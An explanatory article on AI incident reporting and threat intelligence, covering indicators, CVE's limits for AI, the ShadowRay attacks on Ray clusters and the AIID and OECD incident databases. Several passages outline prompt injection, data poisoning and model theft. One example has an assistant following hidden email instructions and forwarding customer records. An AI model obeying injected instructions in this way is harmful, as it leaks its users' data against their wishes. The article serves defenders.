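# AI incident reporting and cyber threat intelligence

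## What threat intelligence is and what it needs from incident reports

Cyber threat intelligence is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Defenders use it to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system caused harm or, under broader definitions, could have caused it. The two fields overlap when someone attacks an AI system or uses one to attack someone else. In these cases, incident reports are defenders' main evidence of which attacks happen in practice.

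Sharing is worth the effort because a victim who describes an attack gives later targets a chance to block it. Attackers use the same attack on many targets, but each victim sees only its own case, as *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research and of working analysts, points out.

The *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "threat information" as anything that might help an organisation protect itself or spot an attacker. This information becomes threat intelligence once somebody has combined it with other information, analysed it and added the context that a decision needs. For example, an analyst can turn a list of suspicious network addresses into intelligence by explaining who used them, when and for what.

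Threat intelligence comes from government emergency response teams, software makers' security teams, commercial security firms and independent researchers. Organisations in the same sector also exchange it through membership bodies called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Ordinary companies produce it too, when their staff examine a break-in and write down what they found. An administrator may use a report to add an address to a firewall's block list within minutes, while a security chief may use the same report to plan next year's network. Small firms have a lot to gain. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), published by the body that standardises internet protocols, gives the example of a subcontractor that makes one critical part, has only basic security and gets its warnings from the large company it supplies.

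### From one attack to a shared warning

Practitioners describe threat intelligence as a cycle in which people collect evidence, analyse it, share the result and act on it. What recipients learn from the finished product then shapes what the team looks for next. O'Reilly's *The Threat Intelligence Cycle* has five phases, which military intelligence also uses: planning, collection, processing, production and dissemination. Jongman's *The CTI Process Hyperloop* (2023) lists six because it treats analysis as a separate phase.

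Vasan and colleagues give the example of an attack that begins when an employee opens a PDF attached to an email. A script in the PDF downloads malware, which contacts a command-and-control server, the machine the attacker uses to send it commands. The malware then scans the company's internal network and finds a database service with the Log4Shell flaw, numbered CVE-2021-44228 in CVE, the public list of disclosed software vulnerabilities. It uses the flaw to break in and sends out gigabytes of data over an encrypted channel.

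The victim's defences pick up pieces of this. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running suspicious files, identifies the PDF. A network monitor flags the traffic to the attacker's server, and software on the machines logs the scanning. All of these records are full of the victim's own machine names and internal addresses, so an analyst has to rework them before anyone else can use them:

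1. The analyst separates the attacker's traces from everything else. The server's address is worth sharing and the names of the infected machines are not. Some cases are harder, because attackers often use legitimate programs that came with the computer, and a warning against those programs would set off false alarms everywhere.
2. The analyst translates the observed behaviour into a shared vocabulary, usually ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods run by the research organisation MITRE. Breaking in through Log4Shell becomes technique T1190.
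3. The analyst removes whatever identifies the victim or its staff.
4. The analyst converts the result into the form each audience needs, perhaps a public article plus a file in STIX, a standard machine-readable format for exchanging threat intelligence.

A second organisation receives the file, checks that it is authentic and relevant, tests whether its existing defences would catch the attack, and searches its own network for signs that the attacker is already inside.

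The example contains both basic units of threat intelligence. An indicator of compromise is a trace that suggests a system has come under attack, such as the address of the command-and-control server in this example. Another common indicator is a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attacker's behavior at three levels of detail. The tactic is the aim (getting into the network), the technique is the general method (a deceptive email), and the procedure is the specific way this attacker did it (a PDF with a script that fetches malware).

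Indicators are easier to use but go out of date faster. Paine explains this with the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks evidence by how hard it is for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom because, although they identify a file exactly, any trivial change to the file produces a new hash. Network addresses and domain names are a little harder to replace. Artefacts such as the timing of malware's connections to its server rank above them, followed by the attacker's tools. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top because changing them can mean inventing a new attack. They are also the hardest for a defender to work out, and they are less precise.

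Paine adds that an indicator is of little use without context. If defenders know which attacker used an address, at what stage of the attack and how recently, they can decide whether to log, watch or block connections to it. Without that context they are guessing, and may block a legitimate machine that the attacker had used temporarily.

An analyst generally wants an incident report to include dated traces of the attack, if the victim kept any; the method, in enough detail for someone else to recognise it; the weakness that let the attacker in; and some reason to believe that the event happened as described. A report that names a victim and a harm but no method may still be valuable to a regulator or a historian, but a firewall administrator can't act on it.

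Few organisations produce threat intelligence in quantity. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) used watermarked network indicators to track program files through the security industry. Vasan and colleagues report that the study found 67% of security vendors analyse threats but only 17% share intelligence. The labour involved may partly explain this. When Vasan and colleagues asked a small sample of 18 practitioners at five organisations for their main ways of turning logs into intelligence, 15 chose scripts that parse the data and 13 chose manual analysis, while five chose machine learning and three chose large language models. Seventeen of the 18 named the exposure of private information as a difficulty in sharing, and 13 said logs were too noisy to extract the relevant events from.

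Current language models can do some of this work. Vasan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on sandbox records of real malware. The models raised far fewer false alarms than fixed rules but found only a quarter to a third of the indicators that human analysts had labelled.

### What an AI system adds for an attacker

An AI system runs on ordinary computers, so everything above applies to it as well. It also brings some targets of its own:

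- the training data, meaning the examples from which the model learned;
- the weights, the numbers that training produced, which come close to being the model itself, since somebody who copies them can usually run it;
- the prompts, meaning the text that the model receives in use, including the operator's standing instructions;
- the connected tools and data: a diagram by Vassilev, presented at NIST, links a language model to programs that write email or call other services, and to documents, databases and the web;
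- the public repositories, such as Hugging Face, from which developers download models that strangers have uploaded.

Prompt injection is one of three recurring kinds of attack. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator or user. Cisco distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions in, from indirect injection, where they arrive through a third party's material, such as a web page or an incoming email. Indirect injection is more worrying for a model with connected tools, because the person using it may never see the hostile text.

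In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the model learns something false or harmful. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, considers this difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists real cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a malware-sharing platform, causing the threat intelligence service VirusTotal to misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new material after their release, which let outsiders influence their training. According to Vassilev, however, attackers can cause failures by poisoning only about 0.001% of the data.

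In model theft, an attacker copies a model's weights or reconstructs the model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. Research that NIST cites found that queries cannot recover an exact copy but can produce a substitute that does the same task about as well. Model theft is often a step towards further attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's internals can design stronger attacks on it.

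The usual indicators fit poisoned downloads quite well. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reprints the hashes of four malicious model files that the security firm ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, along with the repository names and one network address. A defender can search for those today. But hashes are at the bottom of the pyramid, and an attacker who saves the model again with a small change gets a new hash. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes. Two codes that differ in only a few positions suggest that one file is a reworked version of the other. Malware analysts already use such methods, but Krawczyk and colleagues did not test whether they work on models.

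Prompt injection fits much worse than malware because the attack is written in ordinary language and the attacker can easily reword it. Researchers have built collections of injection attempts for study and for benchmarking defences, but the security firm HiddenLayer recommended only four of the 11 it rated. The largest one it rejected has 602,000 unlabelled samples. A description of the method will probably stay useful longer than any list of exact wordings, so a careful incident report is more valuable for prompt injection than for malware.

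### Three kinds of source

Krawczyk and colleagues sort the existing sources on AI security into three groups, and each group answers a different question.

Vulnerability-oriented sources record weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The main example is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), to which volunteers submit weaknesses in AI systems. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. The report they reproduce describes a program whose sentiment rating for a neutral sentence about where a film was shot changes with the country named. This bias is a real fault, but it doesn't involve an attacker.

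Incident-oriented sources record what happened, to whom and with what consequences. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection compiled mostly from press reports. Many of the incidents it covers have little to do with security, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error.

Adversary-oriented sources describe how attackers operate. The main example here is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue, modelled on ATT&CK, of methods used against AI systems.

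Defenders need to combine information about vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries. Suppose a company's developers download models from a public repository. They can learn from a vulnerability source that certain file formats allow a model to run hidden code when a program loads it. That is a reason for caution, but software has far more weaknesses than anyone has time to fix. An incident source might show that somebody lost data this way last spring, which would be a reason to address this weakness sooner. An adversary source would describe how attackers disguise and upload such files, so the company would know what to search for. Krawczyk and colleagues argue more generally that a list of weaknesses does not explain how anyone exploits them, and that it becomes useful for detection and response when analysts combine it with evidence from real incidents and knowledge of attackers' methods.

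Their paper is a literature review based on searches of Google Scholar and Scopus. They tested no working system and leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future research. They judge ATLAS and the AIID to be the most mature and reliable sources based on their reading, without measuring accuracy or coverage. The three-way division still helps readers see quickly which question they can answer with a given database.

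Finding the right database is hard, even in conventional security. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty years of openly published threat reports and concludes that knowledge of who attacks whom over the long run remains fragmented because structured data is lacking. AI brings in more organisations. McGregor (2026), who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AIID, gave a rough count in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop in May. He counted 5 bodies concerned with vulnerability databases, 23 with incident reporting, 16 with threat intelligence, 19 ISACs, 7 bodies that deal specifically with AI or algorithmic incidents, 6 that track data breaches, 9 in online and child safety, 7 in digital rights, 4 in consumer product safety, 7 commercial risk aggregators and 5 other standards bodies. The total is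 about 108, and his list ends in an ellipsis, which suggests that there are more.

These bodies have different purposes, and several of them can handle the same event. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and a company's AI assistant follows them by forwarding customer records, a breach tracker could log the lost records, an ISAC could warn its members about the email, and the AIID could list the harm if a newspaper covered it. A defender who consulted only one of the three might not learn how the attack worked.

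## How an incident differs from a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a condition, whereas an incident is an event. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) takes its formal definitions from conventional security. It defines a weakness as a type of bug or fault that somebody could exploit to cause a security-relevant error, and a vulnerability as a weakness in an actual system, application or process that a threat could exploit or trigger. An attack is the realisation of a specific threat, and an incident is an occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, application or process.

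An incident requires an occurrence but not damage, because the word "potentially" covers attacks that failed or that somebody stopped halfway. A researcher who breaks into a program on her own laptop has found a vulnerability, but no incident has occurred. Bieringer and colleagues blur this distinction a little, because they also want reports to cover what testers find when they deliberately attack a system. They limit AI security incidents to those caused by attacks, which excludes malfunctions.

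| | Vulnerability | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A condition that lasts until somebody changes the system | An event with a date and usually a victim |
| What counts as proof | A demonstration that other people can repeat | Logs, malware and other traces from the time of the attack |
| Who holds the evidence | Anyone with a copy of the software | Mostly the victim, sometimes a hosting company or an outside researcher |
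| Identifier | Usually a CVE number | No universal one; each database assigns its own |
| What closes the case | A corrected version or a safer configuration | Removing the attacker, replacing stolen passwords and keys, repairing the damage |
| What a defender learns | What to fix | What attackers do in practice and which traces to search for |

One vulnerability can lead to any number of incidents. Log4Shell, the flaw in the previous section's example, let many attackers into many companies. A single incident can also depend on several weaknesses, including human ones that don't get CVE numbers. The attack in that example began when an employee opened a PDF.

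Some incidents involve no identifiable flaw. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP attacked BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to different language models. Malicious versions of LiteLLM then appeared on the Python Package Index, from which developers download software, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* (2026). Installing one put a developer at risk even if the genuine program had no bug. When a model behaves badly, Bieringer and colleagues point out that polluted data, reused weights and faulty code can all be responsible, and that it may be impossible to prove which one was.

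### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a large model, over a cluster of machines. The company Anyscale maintains it and lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. Ray's dashboard has a Jobs API, which programs use to submit jobs to the cluster. The API did not check who sent a request, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run any command on the machines.

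In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but disputed that the fifth, missing authorisation, was a vulnerability. It called the lack of authentication "a long-standing design decision" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*. Ray is designed to run the code it receives, and its documentation told users to keep it inside a protected network. Anyscale intended to add authentication later, but doing so was complicated and could break existing installations.

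The argument is coherent, but many users did not deploy Ray that way. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* made the attacks public in March 2024. It found that Ray's own deployment guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on clusters, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo Security consulted had not heard of the Jobs API or the reported flaw.

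The flaw received a number, CVE-2023-48022, but the CVE Program does not rule on disagreements of this kind and instead marks the record "disputed". Many scanning tools skip disputed records, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not contain this one at the time. A security team could therefore scan its software, find nothing wrong and still have a Ray dashboard open to the internet. Oligo Security called this a "shadow vulnerability", hence the name ShadowRay.

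Oligo Security found hundreds of clusters, each made up of many machines, that attackers had already taken over. Most contained programs that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers, or reverse shells, which are connections that let an outsider keep sending commands.

The evidence that this went on for about seven months is weaker than the evidence for the break-ins themselves. The first mining program that Oligo Security noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The starting date of 5 September 2023 comes from public internet-scanning data, which showed that the address involved had accepted connections on the relevant port since then. An open port doesn't prove an attack, but if the inference is right, the attackers started before anyone had published the flaw. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, the entry for this campaign in the ATT&CK catalogue, also lists September 2023 as the start, but it cites Oligo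 Security for the date, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars, based on clusters observed over a few weeks. The only price in its report is the annual cost of renting a top machine from Amazon's cloud, which could reach $858,480. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Oligo Security did not publish the rest of the calculation, and it did not estimate what the victims lost or what the attackers earned. It did find one attacker's account ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a mining pool, where miners combine their computing power.

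A defender could have learned little of this from the vulnerability record. The description in MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) names two versions of Ray, states that a remote attacker can run code through the job submission interface, and notes Anyscale's objection. The severity score is 9.8 out of 10. On 29 March 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment, which lists exploitation as "poc", for proof of concept. That would mean attack code existed but CISA knew of no real attacks. Oligo Security's report was already out, and according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48022*, the company VulnCheck had added the flaw to its private list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 March. The exploitation field was still "poc" when MITRE updated the record in December 2025.

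The incident evidence was much richer. The job history on one or more of the clusters showed that attackers had repeatedly and successfully read the file that holds password hashes, so the theft of those hashes is well documented. Oligo Security also found database passwords, private keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack on machines that attackers controlled, but it established only that the attackers could have used them. A stolen Hugging Face token, for example, might have let them replace a company's published models with infected ones.

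The investigation also uncovered how the attackers tracked their victims. They submitted a job that made the machine look up an address under oast[.]fun, a free public service for security testers, and the lookup showed them which machine had run the job. Other defenders can search their network logs for that domain, but they have to check each match because legitimate testers use the service too.

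*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo Security, described a second campaign, in which new attackers were using the same flaw in November 2025, possibly since September 2024. They used Ray's own scheduling functions to install mining software on every machine in a cluster. They used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice, and they shut down rival miners. Infected machines fetched updated instructions every 15 minutes from a project on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. GitLab removed the project on 5 November, and five days later the attackers had a new one on GitHub.

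Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in the first investigation. They confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or already taken over, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Oligo Security recommends monitoring running systems and sells software that does this, so it has some interest in reporting a large number.

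Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed" and then call the problem a configuration vulnerability. Both descriptions seem fair. People can disagree indefinitely about whether CVE-2023-48022 is a vulnerability, because that depends on where they draw the boundary of the product, but nobody disputes that the break-ins happened.

Some of the gaps have since closed. Google's OSV database now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), though it is still marked as disputed. Users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can also turn on token authentication, which requires a secret code with each request. Because this is optional, upgrading alone does not protect them.

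### AI flaws that CVE handles well and badly

CVE accepts AI products on the same terms as other software. Its rules forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding a case solely because the technology is AI. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) call this "technology-neutral assignments".

This works well for the software around a model. CVE-2026-42271, for instance, is a flaw in LiteLLM. Two functions for previewing a connection to an outside tool accepted a full configuration from the user, including a command to run, so any logged-in user could run commands on the host machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw affects versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7. An administrator can check the installed version and upgrade to fix the flaw.

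Now suppose a certain sentence makes a company's chatbot reveal private data. The company may adjust the model behind the chatbot without announcing a new version, so there may be no version number to put in the record. It can train the model to refuse that sentence, but a reworded one may work next week. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the sentence might work in three attempts out of ten. A tester who tries it once and fails can't tell whether anyone has fixed the problem. The same sentence may also work on other companies' models, which makes it unclear whose vulnerability it is.

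Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and "adversarial AI". The LiteLLM flaw would presumably belong to the supply chain and the chatbot's to adversarial AI. Maugeri was unsure whether CVE was ready to capture AI-related vulnerabilities adequately. A CVE Board member warned that outside organisations might define the scope of AI entries if the programme didn't do so soon. Before VulnCon 2025, an AI working group was drafting a document on the subject for the Board to review.

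A narrow scope also has risks. Guidance from the CVE Program advises against assigning a CVE number when outsiders can reach a program only if it is installed in a way its maker doesn't support. Anyscale made a very similar argument against CVE-2023-48022, and attackers have since run two campaigns against installations of that kind.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers much of what CVE handles badly. Its classification includes security, ethics and performance, so a biased or inaccurate model qualifies for an entry. AVID has two kinds of entry, vulnerabilities and reports, and one vulnerability can have several reports attached. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the reports as concrete incidents, but their example, the biased sentiment rating, is a test result that somebody posted on Twitter, and the entry lists no victim. Bieringer and colleagues cite two of AVID's vulnerability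 entries, on malicious software components and on bypassed malware detectors, as examples of real exploits. Anyone looking for incidents in AVID therefore has to read both kinds of entry.

AVID has also grown quickly. Bieringer and colleagues counted 53 entries in June 2025, and Krawczyk and colleagues found 50 in March 2026. AVID (2026) has since published a report numbered 1,291 for 2026, which suggests more than a thousand reports for that year, although some lower numbers may be unused. The report repeats the CVE description of the ShadowRay flaw and adds a note on why Ray counts as AI software. If many of the others also copy CVE records, AVID's growth has made AI-related flaws easier to find in one place but has added few new ones and even fewer incidents.

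### Whether AI security needs its own reporting system

Bieringer and colleagues argue that existing reporting methods are "doomed to fail" for AI security. They make the argument against two kinds of method.

The first is the reporting of AI harms in general. The draft standards build on a 29-field format from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which records details such as who was harmed and how. None of the fields covers the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. Someone who receives such a report can't tell which companies need a private warning before the details become public.

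The second is conventional vulnerability reporting. A CVE record is useful because it describes a weakness that people did not know about. Attacks on models are mostly variations on known types, such as altering an input so that the model misjudges it, and nearly every model is open to some of them, so reporting that another model is vulnerable adds little. Reports should instead show which of these weaknesses attackers use, and with what inputs. Researchers know dozens or hundreds of ways to compute a harmful change to an input, so a tester can't try them all and needs to know where to begin.

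Fixing the problem is also harder. In ordinary disclosure, the finder tells the software maker, waits an agreed period while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. If nobody knows how to fix the model, the waiting period loses much of its purpose. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would spread the burden and give providers time to restrict access or add other protections. They don't fully address the worry that a batch of working attacks would also be useful to attackers.

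Secrecy is another obstacle. Companies often treat their models and training data as trade secrets, so other people can't inspect the faulty part as they can with a published program. Bieringer and colleagues propose demonstrating the same problem on a public model. If a particular string made a private model repeat its training data, for example, the victim could show the effect on a public one, and other providers could then test their own models. This works only if the victim has correctly identified the cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be hard or impossible.

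They also note that the importance of an error depends on the application. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but a nuisance at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. The method behind a loss matters too, because a company that reads only "model stolen" in a report can't tell whether to protect its own file server or limit its queries.

The case for extending existing practice starts with current attacks. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that conventional security incidents are still more common than attacks on models, and that CVE can be relevant to machine-learning software. ShadowRay was an attack on AI infrastructure, but it exploited a missing permission check, a kind of weakness security staff have understood for decades. The failures were in the handling of a disputed record and in the scanners that skipped it, and a separate AI reporting system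 would not have fixed either.

The existing lists can also expand to cover new kinds of weakness. CWE (2024), the catalogue of weakness types that accompanies CVE, gained an entry on prompt injection after an employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted one in June 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme. It also reports that people were already submitting an average of 174 CVEs a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025, which is a reason for caution. Bieringer and colleagues expect attacks on AI to produce incidents query by query, and a system that examines each case by hand could not keep up if it treated every successful prompt as a separate vulnerability.

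"Doomed to fail" is probably too strong, because several of their own proposals, such as recording exact model versions and listing the models and data in a product, would fit into existing practice. Their argument is more convincing for model behaviour, where a process designed to end with a patch has no clear end point.

### Known exploited vulnerabilities

Evidence from incidents can change what defenders do about a vulnerability by leading CISA to add it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. A flaw that nobody has used is not listed, even if it has a high severity score.

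When CISA created the catalogue in 2021, it ordered US federal agencies to deal with most newly listed flaws within two weeks. Since June 2026, CISA (2026) has required agencies to set deadlines based on four factors: whether the affected machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain. In some cases an agency must also check whether somebody broke in before it installed the patch, because the patch closes the vulnerability but may not remove an attacker who is already inside.

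AI software has appeared in the catalogue repeatedly in 2026. In May, Paganini reported in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026) that attackers had exploited a LiteLLM flaw within days of its publication. The flaw let them read and possibly change LiteLLM's database. CISA added the command-running flaw in LiteLLM in June. In August it added a flaw in Langflow that could let attackers run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

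An entry confirms that attacks have happened but may give no details of them. When CISA listed the second LiteLLM flaw, Help Net Security found no details of the attacks. An administrator knew to upgrade by 22 June but had no addresses or file hashes to search for.

CISA added Ray to the catalogue on 17 August 2026, though for a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that agencies had until 20 August to fix it or stop running the software. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Ray had tried to block browser-based attacks by checking a label that browsers can change. The flaw affects versions before 2.52.0, so agencies could fix it by upgrading.

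The ShadowRay flaw was still missing from the catalogue in May 2026, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), more than two years after Oligo Security published evidence of attacks. The third condition is the most likely reason, since OpenCVE lists no fix from the maker. Prompt injection into a model faces the same obstacle and often a second one, because many cases never receive a CVE number. Under the present rules, even good evidence of repeated attacks would not get such a case into the catalogue.

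## Public databases compiled from news reports

Public AI incident databases collect cases of harm, mostly from news articles. Unlike CISA's catalogue, which is built around numbered software flaws, they include cases in which nobody has identified a flaw. Two of the best known are the AIID, where human editors review each entry, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, where language models do most of the sorting.

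### From a news article to an entry

In September 2026, one of the newest entries on the AIID's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was about an Australian patient who had let her urologist use an AI tool to transcribe an appointment. According to the Australian broadcaster ABC, the tool made up a claim that she was taking illegal drugs. No attacker was involved, but entries about attacks go through the same steps.

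The AIID calls a source document, such as a news article, court filing or company disclosure, a "report", and anyone can submit one. The submitter enters its web address, title, author and date, and copies in the full text. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to preserve the wording because the report is the evidence for everything they write later.

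An editor then searches the database for the same event. If it is already there, the new report is added to the existing incident, even if it covers a later lawsuit or fine. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. When a regulator later investigates, its notice goes into the same record as the first local news story.

If the event is new, the editor checks whether a specific event took place, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether somebody suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and whether there is adequate evidence. To judge the cause, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. The transcription case passes easily because the tool itself produced the false claim.

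The editor then fills in the core fields: a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the system's developer, its deployer (whoever operated or used it), the people harmed and the systems involved. The date should be when the event happened, or the article's publication date as a last resort. The transcription entry's title includes the word "Reportedly" because the AIID records allegations without investigating them. After a final check, the entry went online as incident 1695, with the ABC article as report 7975.

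The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. It attributes 902 new incidents to Atherton, 156 to anonymous submitters, and 93 to the next named person. Anyone may submit an incident, but the database's coverage depends heavily on what one editor finds and has time to process.

*Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that the AIID accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules because experts have never agreed on what counts as AI. Early entries may therefore have met different criteria from recent ones.

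### Incidents, issues and variants

The AIID counts both harm and "near harm" as incidents. An event is near harm if it could readily have led to harm but something outside the AI system prevented it, as when a scammer clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer. A robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down is usually not near harm, because the safeguard worked as designed.

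Atherton and McGregor apply the same idea to security. A failed attack can qualify if a real target came close to harm and an outside event or a failed step prevented it. A blocked probe or a researcher's demonstration normally does not qualify. This excludes trivial cases, but also many attacks that a working defence stopped, and other defenders would like to know which defences worked.

By 2022 the review queue had filled with articles about risks that had not yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced a separate category for them, the "issue". One example is an article about researchers who fooled an image classifier by slightly altering street signs, a trick nobody had used to cause harm. Many security issues are therefore vulnerabilities in the sense of the previous section, but the category is wider. Another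 article, which warned about deepfakes in online relationships, did not qualify as an incident because it gave no specific example.

A "variant" is a new incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has a similar cause and harm. McGregor and colleagues introduced the term because a popular language model can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way, and editors can't write a full entry for each. They also hoped that recording variants would produce large collections of harm-causing inputs that developers could use as tests. Such a collection would be valuable against prompt injection. But editors can identify a variant only if they know which system was involved in both cases, and news articles often leave that out.

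### Hard cases for editors

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 750 incidents to describe problems with this scheme.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the process came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care. Editors can count the scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one, and their choice changes any incident total that includes it.

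Attack campaigns raise the same difficulty. Paeth and colleagues discuss Russian disinformation, which consists of many separate pieces that journalists usually describe as one operation. Under the 2026 rules, editors can create one entry for the whole campaign and another for an event within it if that event has its own documented date, victim or consequence. By this standard, the hundreds of clusters that attackers took over in ShadowRay could count as a single incident, so the number of incidents does not measure the number of victims.

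Repeated failures can also be hard to tell apart. The AIID has several entries on crashes involving the same car models, but the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell whether the crashes had the same cause. Other harms are so diffuse that no individual victim can be identified. One entry covers a claim that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result.

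The most serious problem for security is that some facts are unavailable to anyone. Editors working from public sources rarely know a model's exact configuration. The company that ran the system knows more, but its logs may not have captured the relevant inputs and outputs, or someone may have deliberately destroyed the records. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a mandatory reporting scheme would have to allow for missing information. They recommend recording uncertainty openly. GMF, one of the AIID's optional classification schemes, does this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

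### Reports, incidents and identifiers

One incident can have many reports, so AIID's totals for incidents and reports differ. Krawczyk and colleagues give 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. They took the figures from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate project that classifies AIID entries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a paper from April 2026, gives 1,460 incidents. In May, McGregor put the number of reports at 6,173.

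By late September, the newest incident on the home page was number 1697 and its report was number 7977. These numbers are identifiers, not totals. When editors find that two entries describe the same event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other entry, so the highest number can exceed the number of incidents. For the same reason, the difference between 6,173 and 7977 does not mean that 1,804 reports arrived over the summer.

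### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD collects far more material, with much less human review. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that handles over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". Each day the monitor's software retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.

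OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out events that seem irrelevant based on their summaries. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each event's articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among them, even if its summary suggested a different one. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write the event's title, summary and details such as the severity and type of harm.

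To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten summaries already in the monitor that are closest to each new one. It then uses the o3-mini model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. This is a particular weakness for security, because investigators often need weeks to work out how an attack happened, and their findings may be listed separately from the original story.

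| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Where material comes from | Articles and documents that people submit | News events that software retrieves daily |
| Who applies the definition | Human editors | Language models |
| What "incident" means | Harm or near harm | Actual harm; plausible future harm is a "hazard" |
| Size in *A pragmatic classification framework* | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
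| Late articles | Editors add them to the existing incident | They often become duplicates |
| Main constraint | Editors' time | Accuracy of the automated sorting |

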